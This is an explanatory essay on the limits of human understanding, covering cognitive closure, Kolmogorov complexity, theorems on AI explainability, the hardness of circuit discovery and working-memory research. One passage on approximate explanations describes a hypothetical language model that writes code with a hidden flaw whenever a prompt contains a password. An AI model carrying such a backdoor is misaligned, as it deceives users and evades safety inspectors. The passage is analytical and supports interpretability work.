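No actual person has unlimited memory. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that this matters, based on a standard result in computer science that simpler machines cannot recognise some patterns that more complex ones can. A brain without paper to write on is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and such a machine cannot, for example, check whether brackets match if they may be nested to any depth.

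Deutsch replies that people can add memory as needed, and that the remaining limits apply to everyone. Some route-planning problems would take any computer longer than the age of the universe, so aliens could not solve them either. If the universe contains only a finite amount of usable matter, that would limit all computation, but the limit would come from the universe and not from human brains. This seems right, so neither example is a case of cognitive closure.

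Limits of speed and memory still matter a great deal in practice. Deutsch wrote that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, replied that by the same reasoning he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. This is a good objection to the claim of equality, but not to the narrower claim that Häggström could learn any idea Carlsen has about chess.

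A more serious difficulty is that writing lets a person store more information, but not consider more of it at once. If understanding a system means seeing how its parts depend on one another, a person may need to think about many parts together, and psychologists find that people can hold only a few things in mind at a time. Deutsch expects add-ons for the brain to solve this eventually. The contributor who brought up kindergarten agrees that a person whose brain slowly merged with better hardware "could come to understand anything", but doubts that this future self could explain it all to the present one.

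### Aids to thought and the burden of proof

Boudry and colleagues argue from what writing, mathematics, instruments and collaboration have already done, and their argument does not depend on a step from emulating a system to understanding it. They stress that these aids combine. X-ray film turns something invisible into a picture, mathematics turns a set of pictures into the positions of atoms, and a journal carries the result to someone who sees how to use it. Metaphors also build on one another. Newton explained how a planet orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top, and Ernest Rutherford later used the orbiting planets to explain the atom. Boudry and colleagues also suggest, only as a possibility, that other animals are like adding machines, which have rigid limits, while people with their tools are more like universal computers.

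They also tell a story that makes the same point as the Cro-Magnon baby. Alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report that a species whose brain evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds will never understand curved space-time. The story is a good answer to anyone who argues from biology alone, but it includes only things people later discovered. If the aliens had also listed something people will never understand, nobody today could identify it.

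All these aids share a weakness in that their output must be something a person can take in. Boudry writes in The Conversation that instruments translate physical processes into a form that human senses can digest. That makes them very good at giving people representational access, but less reliable at helping them understand those representations. Boudry's example is the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives 42 as the answer to the ultimate question, though nobody knows what this means.

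From the open-ended supply of aids, Boudry and colleagues draw a conclusion about the burden of proof. Anyone who says that a problem is a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of aids, including those that nobody has invented yet, would bring people closer to solving it. They add that McGinn would need to know what consciousness is, how the mind is built and why the two do not fit, which is more than his own theory lets him know about consciousness. (This last point goes too far, since colour-blind people can know roughly why they will never see red.)

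Mathematicians have shown that a proof of impossibility can cover tools that do not yet exist. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and his proof covers programs that nobody has written. Deutsch made a similar comparison when he told Patel that a claim of impossibility needs a worked-out explanation, like the ones mathematicians have for undecidable propositions. A warning against hubris is not enough. McGinn says that people will never solve the mind-body problem, so it is fair to ask him for an argument that covers every method they might try.

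Rees does not need to prove that no aid to understanding will ever help, because he says only that some things might be beyond us. Boudry and colleagues accept that possibility, and say it would be hubris to assume that people will one day comprehend every theory. Deutsch's claim, however, is as sweeping as McGinn's. If McGinn must prove that no aid will ever help, Deutsch must prove that some aid always will, and he has not done so. Nobody can see an end to the supply of aids, which is a good reason to keep working on a problem but does not guarantee a solution.

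### Understanding spread over many people

Other people are the most important of these aids, but if a thousand specialists and their machines work something out, it is not obvious who understands it. Dennett calls what such groups achieve "distributed comprehension". Boudry and colleagues cite his view that looking for understanding only in individuals is a mere prejudice that comes from admiring the lone genius "who has it all figured out".

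Yet a group can do what none of its members could do alone and still not understand what it has done. Dennett's well-known example is termites, which build elaborate castles although there is "no architect termite" (Tufts Now, *Why Are There Minds*, 2017). He compares them to a computer that does mathematics without understanding it.

Unlike a termite colony, a team of physicists can answer questions about its work. Someone on the team can say why the detector needs such a strong magnet. If that person took a figure on trust from a colleague, the colleague can say where it came from. The physicists pass on reasons along with results. As long as they can do so whenever one person relies on another's work, the team can collectively explain how the parts of the work depend on each other, even if no member could explain the whole.

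Dividing the work of understanding a system among specialists fails if a machine supplies a figure that everyone trusts but nobody can explain. No one then understands that part of the system, and hiring more specialists to work on the parts around it will not help. Dividing the work can also delay discoveries, because some explanations occur to people only when they see two facts together, and a group can have both facts for years without any one person connecting them.

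### One calculation, three ways

Start with 1, double it 1,008 times, and divide the result by 1,009. What is the remainder?

The number to be divided has 304 digits, so doing this in one's head by plain doubling is hopeless. At this point a person understands the question but has no idea of the answer.

A patient clerk could do the calculation on paper by writing about 150,000 digits, which would take more than forty hours at one digit per second. The remainder would be 1. With paper, the clerk can do something that the clerk's brain could not do alone. The clerk understands every step and can explain why doubling a 7 gives a 4 with 1 to carry, but not why the remainder is 1 rather than, say, 500. If a hundred clerks did about ten doublings each and passed the sheets along, they would get the same answer but, like the termites, could not explain it even together.

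A computer does the calculation almost instantly, so its user can try other odd numbers, each time starting from 1, doubling one time fewer than the number, and dividing the result by the number. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1. Most other odd numbers don't; 15, for example, leaves 4. Below 341 the test picks out the odd primes perfectly, so the user may well decide that it always will, but 341 is 11 × 31 and also leaves 1. The user can now predict a great deal and has discovered that there is something about primes to explain, but still doesn't know what it is.

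The explanation is easiest to see with 7. Doubling each of the numbers 1 to 6 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Divided by 7, these leave remainders of 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5, the original six numbers in a different order. The product of the doubled numbers must therefore leave the same remainder as the product of the original ones. The doubled product is 64 times the original product, because it contains six extra 2s. So 7 divides the difference between them, which is 63 times the original product. It does not divide the original product, because it is prime and divides none of the numbers from 1 to 6. It must therefore divide 63, which means that 64 leaves a remainder of 1.

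The same reasoning works for 1,009 and every other odd prime. It fails for 15, because 15 divides the product of the numbers below it, which include 3 and 5. Mathematicians call the general result Fermat's little theorem. Anyone who has followed the argument can give the answer for 10,007, which is also prime, without calculating anything.

So a single person with no paper or computer can now do what took the clerk a working week. The paper and the computer helped reveal the pattern, but understanding came from an idea about reordering the remainders, which neither supplied. Deutsch makes the same point with a run of dominoes, laid out so that one stays standing because a certain number is prime. He told Naval that someone who traced every collision could predict that this domino would not fall, but would still have learned nothing about primes. He added that some arrangements of dominoes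 behave in ways nobody will be able to explain for the next 10,000 years, and that people will never explain others, in which the dominoes never run out.

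## The view that some systems are too complex for any short explanation

Fermat's little theorem replaces 1,008 doublings with a two-paragraph argument, but some calculations may have no such shortcut. Some scientists hold that certain systems, perhaps including large neural networks, have no complete explanation much shorter than the system itself. The barrier would then lie in the system, and it would stop any mind too small to hold the full description, whether human, alien or artificial. Unlike McGinn's view, this one does not depend on which concepts people can form. It also draws on theorems, so we can check how much they prove.

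### Measuring complexity by the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million digits that alternates 010101 and so on has a tiny complexity, because the Python program `print("01" * 500000)` prints all of it and is only twenty characters long. A record of a million coin tosses, written as ones and zeros, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to print it is to write out every digit inside the program.

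Most strings are like the second. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a million of these strings can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

The choice of programming language makes little difference to this measure, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the measure to AI systems, defining a system's complexity as the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the system for every input.

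A string can look far more complex than it is. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a short program can calculate them. No general method can detect all such cases. Suppose a program could work out the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this second program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

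In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that nobody can use a fixed set of axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, which is roughly the length of the axioms themselves. So although people can prove that a network has a short description by finding one, they will never be able to prove that a network the size of GraphCast has none.

### Processes without shortcuts

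Some systems have a very short description and are still hard to predict. Rule 30, a favourite example of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, generates rows of black and white cells. A cell is black in the next row if exactly one of two conditions holds in the current row: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the column containing that cell runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern.

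A program for the first billion rows needs only the rule and the number of rows, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But Wolfram thinks one can learn the colours in the billionth row only by working through the rows above it. He calls such a process computationally irreducible. *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, quotes him as saying that someone who has all the information about a system may still need "an irreducible amount of computational work" to find out what it will do. Such claims are hard to prove. The 1,008 doublings also seemed to require working through every step, until Fermat's theorem supplied a shortcut.

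Wolfram extends the idea to machine learning. He argues that training finds processes that happen to work, whether or not people can understand them. People can trace every step of a trained network but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of it. He thinks restricting training to processes people understand would probably rule out most of its successes. Ball infers that a network may have to be less interpretable to be more powerful, though he expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable".

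However, irreducibility is mainly a limit on prediction, and a network's output is easy to predict by running the network. GraphCast calculates each six-hour step in a fixed number of operations. People still lack an explanation, but an irreducible process can have features that are easy to explain. For example, the pattern of Rule 30 spreads by one cell on each side in every row, so we can work out without running the process that the billionth row must be about two billion cells wide.

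David Krakauer, who heads the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, suggested in a 2020 essay that models detailed enough to predict such systems are too big to understand, and that simpler theories leave out too much to predict well. GraphCast fits this pattern in ordinary weather, where it forecasts better than the physics-based model but is less well understood. In record-breaking extremes, the physics-based model is both better understood and more accurate. Krakauer's trade-off therefore describes much of current practice but does not always hold.

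### Two theorems about explanations

Rao defines an explanation of an AI system as a simpler function that approximates it. The Complexity Gap theorem states that an explanation simpler than the system by more than a fixed constant must give a different output for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's shorter program would also be a program for the system. But by assumption, the system has no program that short.

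This proof guarantees only that a short explanation will differ from the system on at least one input. For example, a system might apply a two-line rule to every input except one, and respond to that one with a million random bits. Its complexity is about a million bits, yet the two-line rule correctly predicts its response to every other input.

In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a theorem that also takes the system's performance into account. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to work out, to any precision, how likely the AI is to give each possible answer. For every question *x*, every answer *y* and every completely faithful explanation *e*,

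−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

With logarithms to base 2, every term is a number of bits.

- **Q(y|x)** is the probability that the AI gives answer *y* to question *x*. The term −log Q(y|x) measures how surprising that answer would be coming from this AI: 0 bits if it is certain, 1 bit if its probability is a half, 10 bits if it is 1 in 1,024. If *y* is the right answer, a good AI has a low figure here.
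- **|e|** is the number of characters in the explanation, and **L** is the largest number of bits that any one character needs, which is 7 for plain English text. So L|e| is the length of the explanation in bits, or slightly more.
- **2 log(L|e| + 1)** is a small charge for marking where the explanation ends. For an explanation of 1,000 characters it comes to about 26 bits.
- **C(y|x)** is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*.
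- **c** is a fixed negative number. It depends on the programming language and on the program that reads explanations, but not on the AI, the question or the answer.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program for printing the answer. Given the question and the explanation, a computer can work out how likely each answer is. It can then use a code that gives likely answers shorter codewords. With a standard construction, the codeword for *y* is at most about 4 bits longer than −log Q(y|x). The explanation and the codeword together amount to a program for *y*, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x).

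Suppose the right answer has a complexity of a million bits, and the AI gives it with probability 1 in 1,024. The first term is then 10 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs about 143,000 characters.

The inequality also holds on average over many questions, and Suzuki and Wang derive a "quadrilemma" from it. A complex task makes the right-hand side large and good performance keeps the first term small, so the explanation must be long to make up the difference. Anyone who wants a short explanation must accept an easier task, a worse AI, or an explanation that does not cover everything the AI does. Suzuki and Wang recommend the last option. They think researchers should explain the behaviour that matters for a system's use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

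### How much the inequality demands

The example of the million-bit answer is less impressive than it looks. One program that prints an answer contains that answer in full, so C(y|x) cannot exceed the length of *y* by more than a constant. An answer with a complexity of a million bits must therefore be at least about 143,000 characters long. If an AI always gives the same answer to a question, a copy of that answer is a completely faithful explanation of what it does with that question. The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and for a yes-or-no question it requires almost no explanation.

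This changes little if the explanation has to cover the whole system. The explanation must then satisfy the inequality for each question separately, so it need only be about as long as the most complex single answer.

Suzuki and Wang also consider the worry that the first term might account for the whole right-hand side, leaving nothing for the explanation to contribute. This happens when the answers are random. Nobody can predict a million coin tosses, so even for the best AI, the result is as surprising as it is complex, and one line is enough to explain how that AI guesses. Their Proposition 7 shows that this does not always happen, using an example with a single blank question and one correct answer, a fixed string as complex as one likes. A perfect AI assigns that answer probability 1, so the explanation has to account for all of the complexity. This settles the worry, but the AI in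 the example only prints the same long string every time, and its explanation is long only because the string is.

The inequality becomes much more demanding when one explanation has to cover many questions. Suzuki and Wang do not work out this case, but their proof carries over if we treat the questions as one long question and their answers as one long answer. Suppose the AI answers a million yes-or-no questions correctly and with certainty. If the answers follow no pattern, an explanation that covers them all needs about a million bits. But one line is enough if every question is of the form "Is 7,346 even?"

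The view therefore depends on whether a short rule underlies the answers to a wide range of questions. Suzuki and Wang accept that their result would cause no difficulty if a short program could do the task. They suspect that no such program exists for language, since nobody could generate text of useful quality before large language models. They call this a hypothesis and say that numerical calculation cannot confirm it.

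Even if this view is right, some of an explanation's length does not make it harder to understand. Language models store the capitals of countries and the birthdays of famous people, which no rule predicts. A complete explanation of a model would have to list them, as an encyclopaedia does. Encyclopaedias are long, but a reader who knows how one is arranged can look up any entry and understand it.

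The inequality also misses some systems that people find opaque. A short program could play perfect chess by trying every continuation to the end of the game, though it would take far longer than the age of the universe. The best move in any position therefore has very low complexity, and the inequality permits a very short explanation of a network that plays chess. In a sense, we already have one for AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the game, the training program and the starting value of its random-number generator determine every final parameter. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, that short text would be a completely faithful explanation of AlphaZero, but nobody could learn from it why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. The inequality misses such cases because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program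 takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list among the limitations of their study.

### Finding an explanation that exists

Even if a network has a short explanation, finding it may take too long. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's neurons that produces some behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how hard such searches are. In one version of the problem, the task is to determine whether any circuit with at most a given number of neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. In the other, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Trying every subset is infeasible even for a hundred neurons, which have about 10³⁰ subsets.

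Both versions are NP-hard. A method that solved either one quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. One of these problems is to find a large group of people who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any set of people, some of whom know each other, into a four-layer network. The number of neurons is the number of people, plus the number of pairs who know each other, plus two. A group of five people who all know each other contains ten such pairs, and the network has a circuit of 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 neurons that does the job exactly when such a group exists. The same construction works for groups of any size, so a method that always found small circuits quickly could also be used to find large groups quickly.

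A follow-up, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, covers many more versions of the problem. Keeping the network shallow does not make the hard ones easy. Nor, in general, does settling for a circuit close to the smallest, or for a method that is only usually right. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reached a similar conclusion about natural networks, even for a researcher with a complete wiring map. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) goes further. It shows that, under certain assumptions, one way of defining the task makes it undecidable, meaning that no program can carry it out in every case. (A network that always stops after a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs is at least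 decidable, since one could in principle test them all.)

All these results are about the problems themselves, so they would hold for aliens and machines as much as for people. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the worst cases in these proofs are networks built to encode a puzzle. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points. Trained networks might be similarly manageable. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, citing experiments in which current methods found circuits that did not behave like the network.

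It is also unclear why understanding should require the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it cannot work without. One way is to switch off neurons one after another until the behaviour fails, and then restore the last one. The resulting circuit may include neurons that do nothing useful, but a person might still understand how it works without knowing whether every neuron is needed.

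### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a bolder claim. (An LLM is a large language model.) Cheng argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
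3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules.
4. But expert systems are much weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules exists, and the abilities that make language models better than expert systems are the ones that rules cannot capture.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. The expert systems that people built were weak, but they contained only the rules that specialists could state in interviews and that engineers had time to type in. A set of rules extracted from a working language model would be different and might be vastly longer, so the failure of the old systems is no evidence about what it could do.

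Cheng also draws on a story from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, about a cook named Ding who carves oxen perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed a moment ago. Cheng argues that discrete rules cannot capture a skill, even in principle, when every variable depends continuously on the others.

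A system whose parts all interact continuously can still follow a short law. In the solar system, every planet continuously pulls on every other, and Newton's law of gravitation, which describes how, fits on one line. Language models are, strictly speaking, discrete, because they run on digital computers, where a 16-bit parameter can take only 65,536 values. The files that engineers load to run a language model already contain a complete description of it as a list of discrete instructions.

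Value and opacity are probably connected, but selection can explain the connection. Decades ago, programmers automated the tasks they could write rules for, so the abilities that seem remarkable in a neural network are mostly ones that nobody had managed to write rules for. Someone may still manage to write them. Cheng still thinks interpretability research can help reduce the most dangerous blind spots.

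### Two terabytes of parameters

If the files are already a complete description, their length is an obvious obstacle. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each fill 2 terabytes. Someone who reads for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. At six characters a word, including the space, that is about 13 gigabytes, so the parameters would take some 150 reading lifetimes. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading without sleep could get through about 4 billion bits a year, and would need four years to read a small model with a billion parameters. Memory is a much tighter limit. The record for memorising π is 70,000 digits, or about 29 kilobytes.

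Even a description short enough to read can fail to explain a system. GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters would take up 73 megabytes at 16 bits each. At the same reading rate, a person could finish them in about a hundred days but would learn almost nothing about hurricanes.

The size of the file is also only an upper bound on how much there is to explain. Engineers often round a model's parameters to 8 or even 4 bits with little effect on its performance, so many of the original bits hardly matter. Different sets of parameters can also produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a layer's 1,000 neurons can be rearranged, along with their connections, in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways without changing any output. A very large set of parameters can also have a short description that looks nothing like it, as AlphaZero's does. Nobody knows how far below 2 terabytes the true figure is for a large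 language model.

### Approximate descriptions

The main reply to the complexity view is that science rarely needs a complete description. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording the position and velocity of each one, at 16 bits a number, would take 300 billion terabytes. Yet the pressure of the air depends, to a very good approximation, only on its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas. Heating a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by a tenth. The gas law is far from a complete description, since it leaves out the motion of individual molecules, so the theorems about complete explanations do not count against it.

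*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that life scientists work at many levels, from molecules and cells to whole ecosystems, and that none is uniquely correct. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event, or can ask how channels in the neuron's membrane produce it by opening and closing. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should likewise choose the level that suits their goal, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception. They criticise the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts.

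The reply shows that a system can be extremely complex in detail and still be easy to understand, but not that every system has a good approximate description. Rao defines κ(δ) as the least complexity an explanation can have if its error is at most δ. When δ is zero, κ(δ) is the full complexity of the system. Whether the system has a good approximate description depends on how fast κ(δ) falls as δ grows.

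Allowing even a small error shortens the description of a gas's pressure from an astronomical length to one line of algebra, because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable and so numerous that their individual differences average out. The description of a record of coin tosses shortens only slowly as more error is allowed. A result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, implies that a description of a million tosses that gets one in ten wrong still needs about 531,000 bits.

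Neural networks are probably harder to explain briefly than a collection of molecules, but easier than a list of coin tosses. Their neurons do different jobs, so averaging is unlikely to help as much as it does with molecules. But training fitted the networks to a world full of regularities, so they have structure that a list of coin tosses lacks. A living cell may be the closest comparison. Biologists have no single equation for a cell, but they have thousands of partial explanations that work well, and no individual biologist knows them all.

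How good an approximation has to be depends partly on where its errors fall. Rao distinguishes the expected error, the average over inputs a system is likely to meet, from the worst-case error, the largest on any input. Suppose a language model has been trained to behave normally unless a prompt contains a certain password, in which case it writes code with a hidden flaw. An explanation that left out the password would be right about nearly every prompt that people type, so its expected error would be close to zero. Its worst-case error would be very large, and it would occur on exactly the prompts that a safety inspector most needs to know about. Engineers who use the gas law do not face this problem, so the law's success is little reassurance to someone looking for rare faults in a network.

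## What psychology has measured about the limits of thought

To understand a system, a person has to see how its parts depend on one another. Psychologists have measured how many things people can relate to one another at once, and usually find about four. Bicycles, tax codes and immune systems all have more than four interacting parts, and people understand them fairly well. So people must have ways around the limit, and it matters whether those ways work for every system.

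### Seven items or four

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) observed that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items. He distinguished the amount of information in a list from the number of chunks, which are groups of items that people have learned through practice to remember as one. Someone who hears the letters I, B, M, C, I, A has six items to remember, or two if they recognize IBM and CIA.

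Nelson Cowan later argued, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), that Miller had meant seven as "a rough estimate and a rhetorical device", and that the real limit is three to five chunks. Much of the evidence comes from a test in which a person glimpses *N* coloured squares, sees them again after a blank screen, and has to say whether a particular one has changed colour. If the person remembers *k* of the squares and guesses about the rest, their success rates on changed and unchanged squares will add up to 1 + *k*/*N*, whichever way they tend to guess. Psychologists can therefore calculate *k* from the two rates. Someone who sees eight squares and is right 70% of the time in both cases has a *k* of 8 × (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 3.2.

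Several groups of researchers, listed in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024), estimate the limit at between five and seven rather than four. Morra and colleagues ran five experiments on two of the tests behind the competing estimates and found that the averages differed by only about one unit when the squares appeared briefly. They attribute this difference to people using one unit of capacity to remember what the test requires them to do.

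Researchers also disagree about whether working memory has a fixed number of places. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) describes two views. One is that people store about four items precisely and lose the rest, and the other is that they store any number of items, but less precisely as the number grows. Chunharas and Brady (2026), in *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory*, reanalysed 137,986 trials from 11 datasets, many of them using displays designed to stop people grouping the items. People grouped them anyway, remembering some colours as more alike than they were and others as more different. The formula for *k* assumes that people remember or forget each square separately, so if Chunharas and Brady are right, "four" may not be a count of anything in the head. It would still fairly summarise how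 little people can take in at a glance, which neither side disputes.

### Four variables at once

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed counting the variables a person has to relate to one another in a single step, a measure closer to understanding than memory for coloured squares. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested it on 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading graphs of statistical data. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented results and an incomplete description, which the participant had to complete correctly.

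One experiment tested academics on problems with interacting variables, some of them about cakes. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which would be a two-way interaction. If the difference between carrot and chocolate were larger when the cakes had icing, the interaction would be three-way, and so on. Such problems can't be solved one variable at a time, because the effect of each variable depends on the others. The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. "I kept losing information," one of them said, according to the press report *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005).

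Thirty people and one type of graph would be thin evidence on their own, but other puzzles also become much harder at about the same point. Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, used a small relative of sudoku, in which each of four shapes appears once in every row and column of a four-by-four grid. The easiest puzzles required looking along one row or column to find the missing shape, the middling ones required combining a row with a column, and the hardest required combining several rows and columns. Two groups, of 40 and 45 people, saw each puzzle for about five seconds:

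| What the solver had to combine | First group correct | Second group correct |
|---|---|---|
| Items in one row or column | 97% | 95% |
| One row and one column | 87% | 81% |
| Several rows and columns | 66% | 56% |

Guessing would give 25% correct answers. If people guessed whenever they could not solve a puzzle, the two groups solved about 55% and 42% of the hardest puzzles, so performance fell steeply but stayed well above chance. Five seconds is also a short time, and many people solve much larger sudokus when they have longer.

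The five-way graphs are also easier to analyze with a pencil. If each variable has two settings, the graph has 32 bars. To measure the five-way interaction, add up the heights of the 16 bars for which an even number of variables are at their second setting, then subtract the heights of the other 16. If the result is zero, there is no five-way interaction. A twelve-year-old could correctly measure the relation that 30 academics could only guess at, but would have no feeling for what the number means. As with the tesseract, people can have representational access without imaginative understanding.

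The experiment does not support the stronger conclusion that Graeme Halford drew from it. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), he says that four dimensions are the most that people can conceive of, and that if the world had five, "we would not be able to understand it". The experimenters chose unfamiliar problems that participants could not break into parts, because they wanted to measure the capacity that remains when the usual methods fail. Physicists in a five-dimensional world would have those methods and centuries to use them. An experiment of this kind can show that people can process only a little information at once, but not that a particular subject is too complex for them to understand in parts.

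### Simulated towns and real bathtubs

Many systems also change while people are trying to understand them. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this with computer simulations, which he describes in *The Logic of Failure*. In one, 48 people each governed the invented town of Lohhausen for ten simulated years, with almost unlimited powers. The program tracked about 2,000 variables. Some mayors left the town prosperous, and others ruined it. In another simulation, 12 people tried to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Many of them provided better medical care and more food, but the population then grew faster than the harvest, and a famine followed.

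None of the participants who served as mayor of the simulated town of Lohhausen could hold its 2,000 variables in mind. Dörner found that the successful ones asked more often why things happened, tested their guesses, and stayed with a problem instead of jumping to the next one, which are all habits people can learn. Lohhausen was within human understanding, because Dörner's team had written all its rules. The participants had to work out those rules from the outside in a few sessions, while the town's fortunes kept changing.

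People also make mistakes about systems far smaller than Lohhausen. Suppose water drains from a bathtub at 50 litres a minute while the tap, which starts at 100 litres a minute, is turned down steadily until it is off after ten minutes. The level rises for as long as more water comes in than goes out, so the bath is fullest after five minutes, when it holds 125 litres more than at the start. An easy mistake is to think that the level falls whenever the flow from the tap falls. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave problems about levels and flows to students in an introductory class at MIT's business school, and many did badly. Researchers who gave the tasks to students elsewhere had similar results. Sterman and Booth Sweeney later found that most of a group of MIT graduate students made the same mistake about the climate, believing that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere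 could level off while emissions continued to exceed what natural processes remove.

A bathtub involves only three quantities (level, inflow and outflow), so limited mental capacity does not explain the students' errors. They misunderstood how a level relates to its flows, which can be stated correctly in one sentence. People can therefore perform poorly on a complex system for reasons unrelated to its complexity, which makes it hard to treat failures in Lohhausen as measurements of a limit.

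### How practice gets round the limit

*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reviews experiments on experts. Chess masters who see a position for five or ten seconds can put almost every piece back in its place, while novices manage three or four. When Chase and Simon repeated the test with the pieces arranged at random, the masters did about as badly as everyone else. Gobet and Simon later found that masters keep a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Chase and Simon concluded that a master remembers groups of pieces that often occur together in games. What counts as a group depends on what the player is thinking about. In another experiment, people learned both go and gomoku, which use the same stones and board, and then saw one arrangement of stones twice. It was rotated and its colours were swapped between viewings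 so that they would not recognise it. When they took it for a go position, they remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in go as of those that mattered in gomoku. When they took it for gomoku, the advantage was reversed.

The most extreme case is Steve Faloon, a college runner who came to Chase and Ericsson's laboratory to repeat back digits read out at one per second. He managed seven on the first day and eight or nine by the fourth, when he told them he could not improve any further. On the fifth day he got past ten, because he had started to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. After two years and 264 sessions he could repeat 82 digits.

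Faloon's underlying capacity seems not to have changed. His memory for consonants did not improve, and his groups of digits never grew beyond three or four. Instead, he sorted the groups into supergroups, again of three or four, and the supergroups into clusters. A second runner learned the system and reached 68 digits. A third trainee, who turned digits into dates and times of day, developed no such hierarchy and stopped improving at about 18 digits, or four groups. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, compare chunks to pointers in a computer program, which store the address of data instead of the data itself. On their account, people can keep only a few pointers in mind, but each can lead to a large amount of material in long-term memory.

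An experiment on computer programmers comes closer to testing understanding than reciting 82 digits does. The most experienced programmers could recall about 18 lines of a short program they had just read, but only about 6 when the lines were scrambled. When they made mistakes, they replaced one variable name with another throughout, or swapped two lines whose order made no difference, so they had forgotten some of the text but remembered what the program did.

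Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, conclude from such evidence that people can acquire skills that get around the basic limits on working memory. This is true of chess, memory for digits and programming, but recurring patterns helped all the experts. A random chessboard has few such patterns, and practice on other random boards would help little.

### Diagrams and other people

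Notation can provide some of the same help without years of practice. In a game that Simon liked to use as an example, two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, never repeating one, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game is hard to play in the head because each player has to remember both sets of numbers and watch for eight winning combinations. It becomes easier if the players write the numbers in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Players can now see at a glance what they previously had to calculate and remember.

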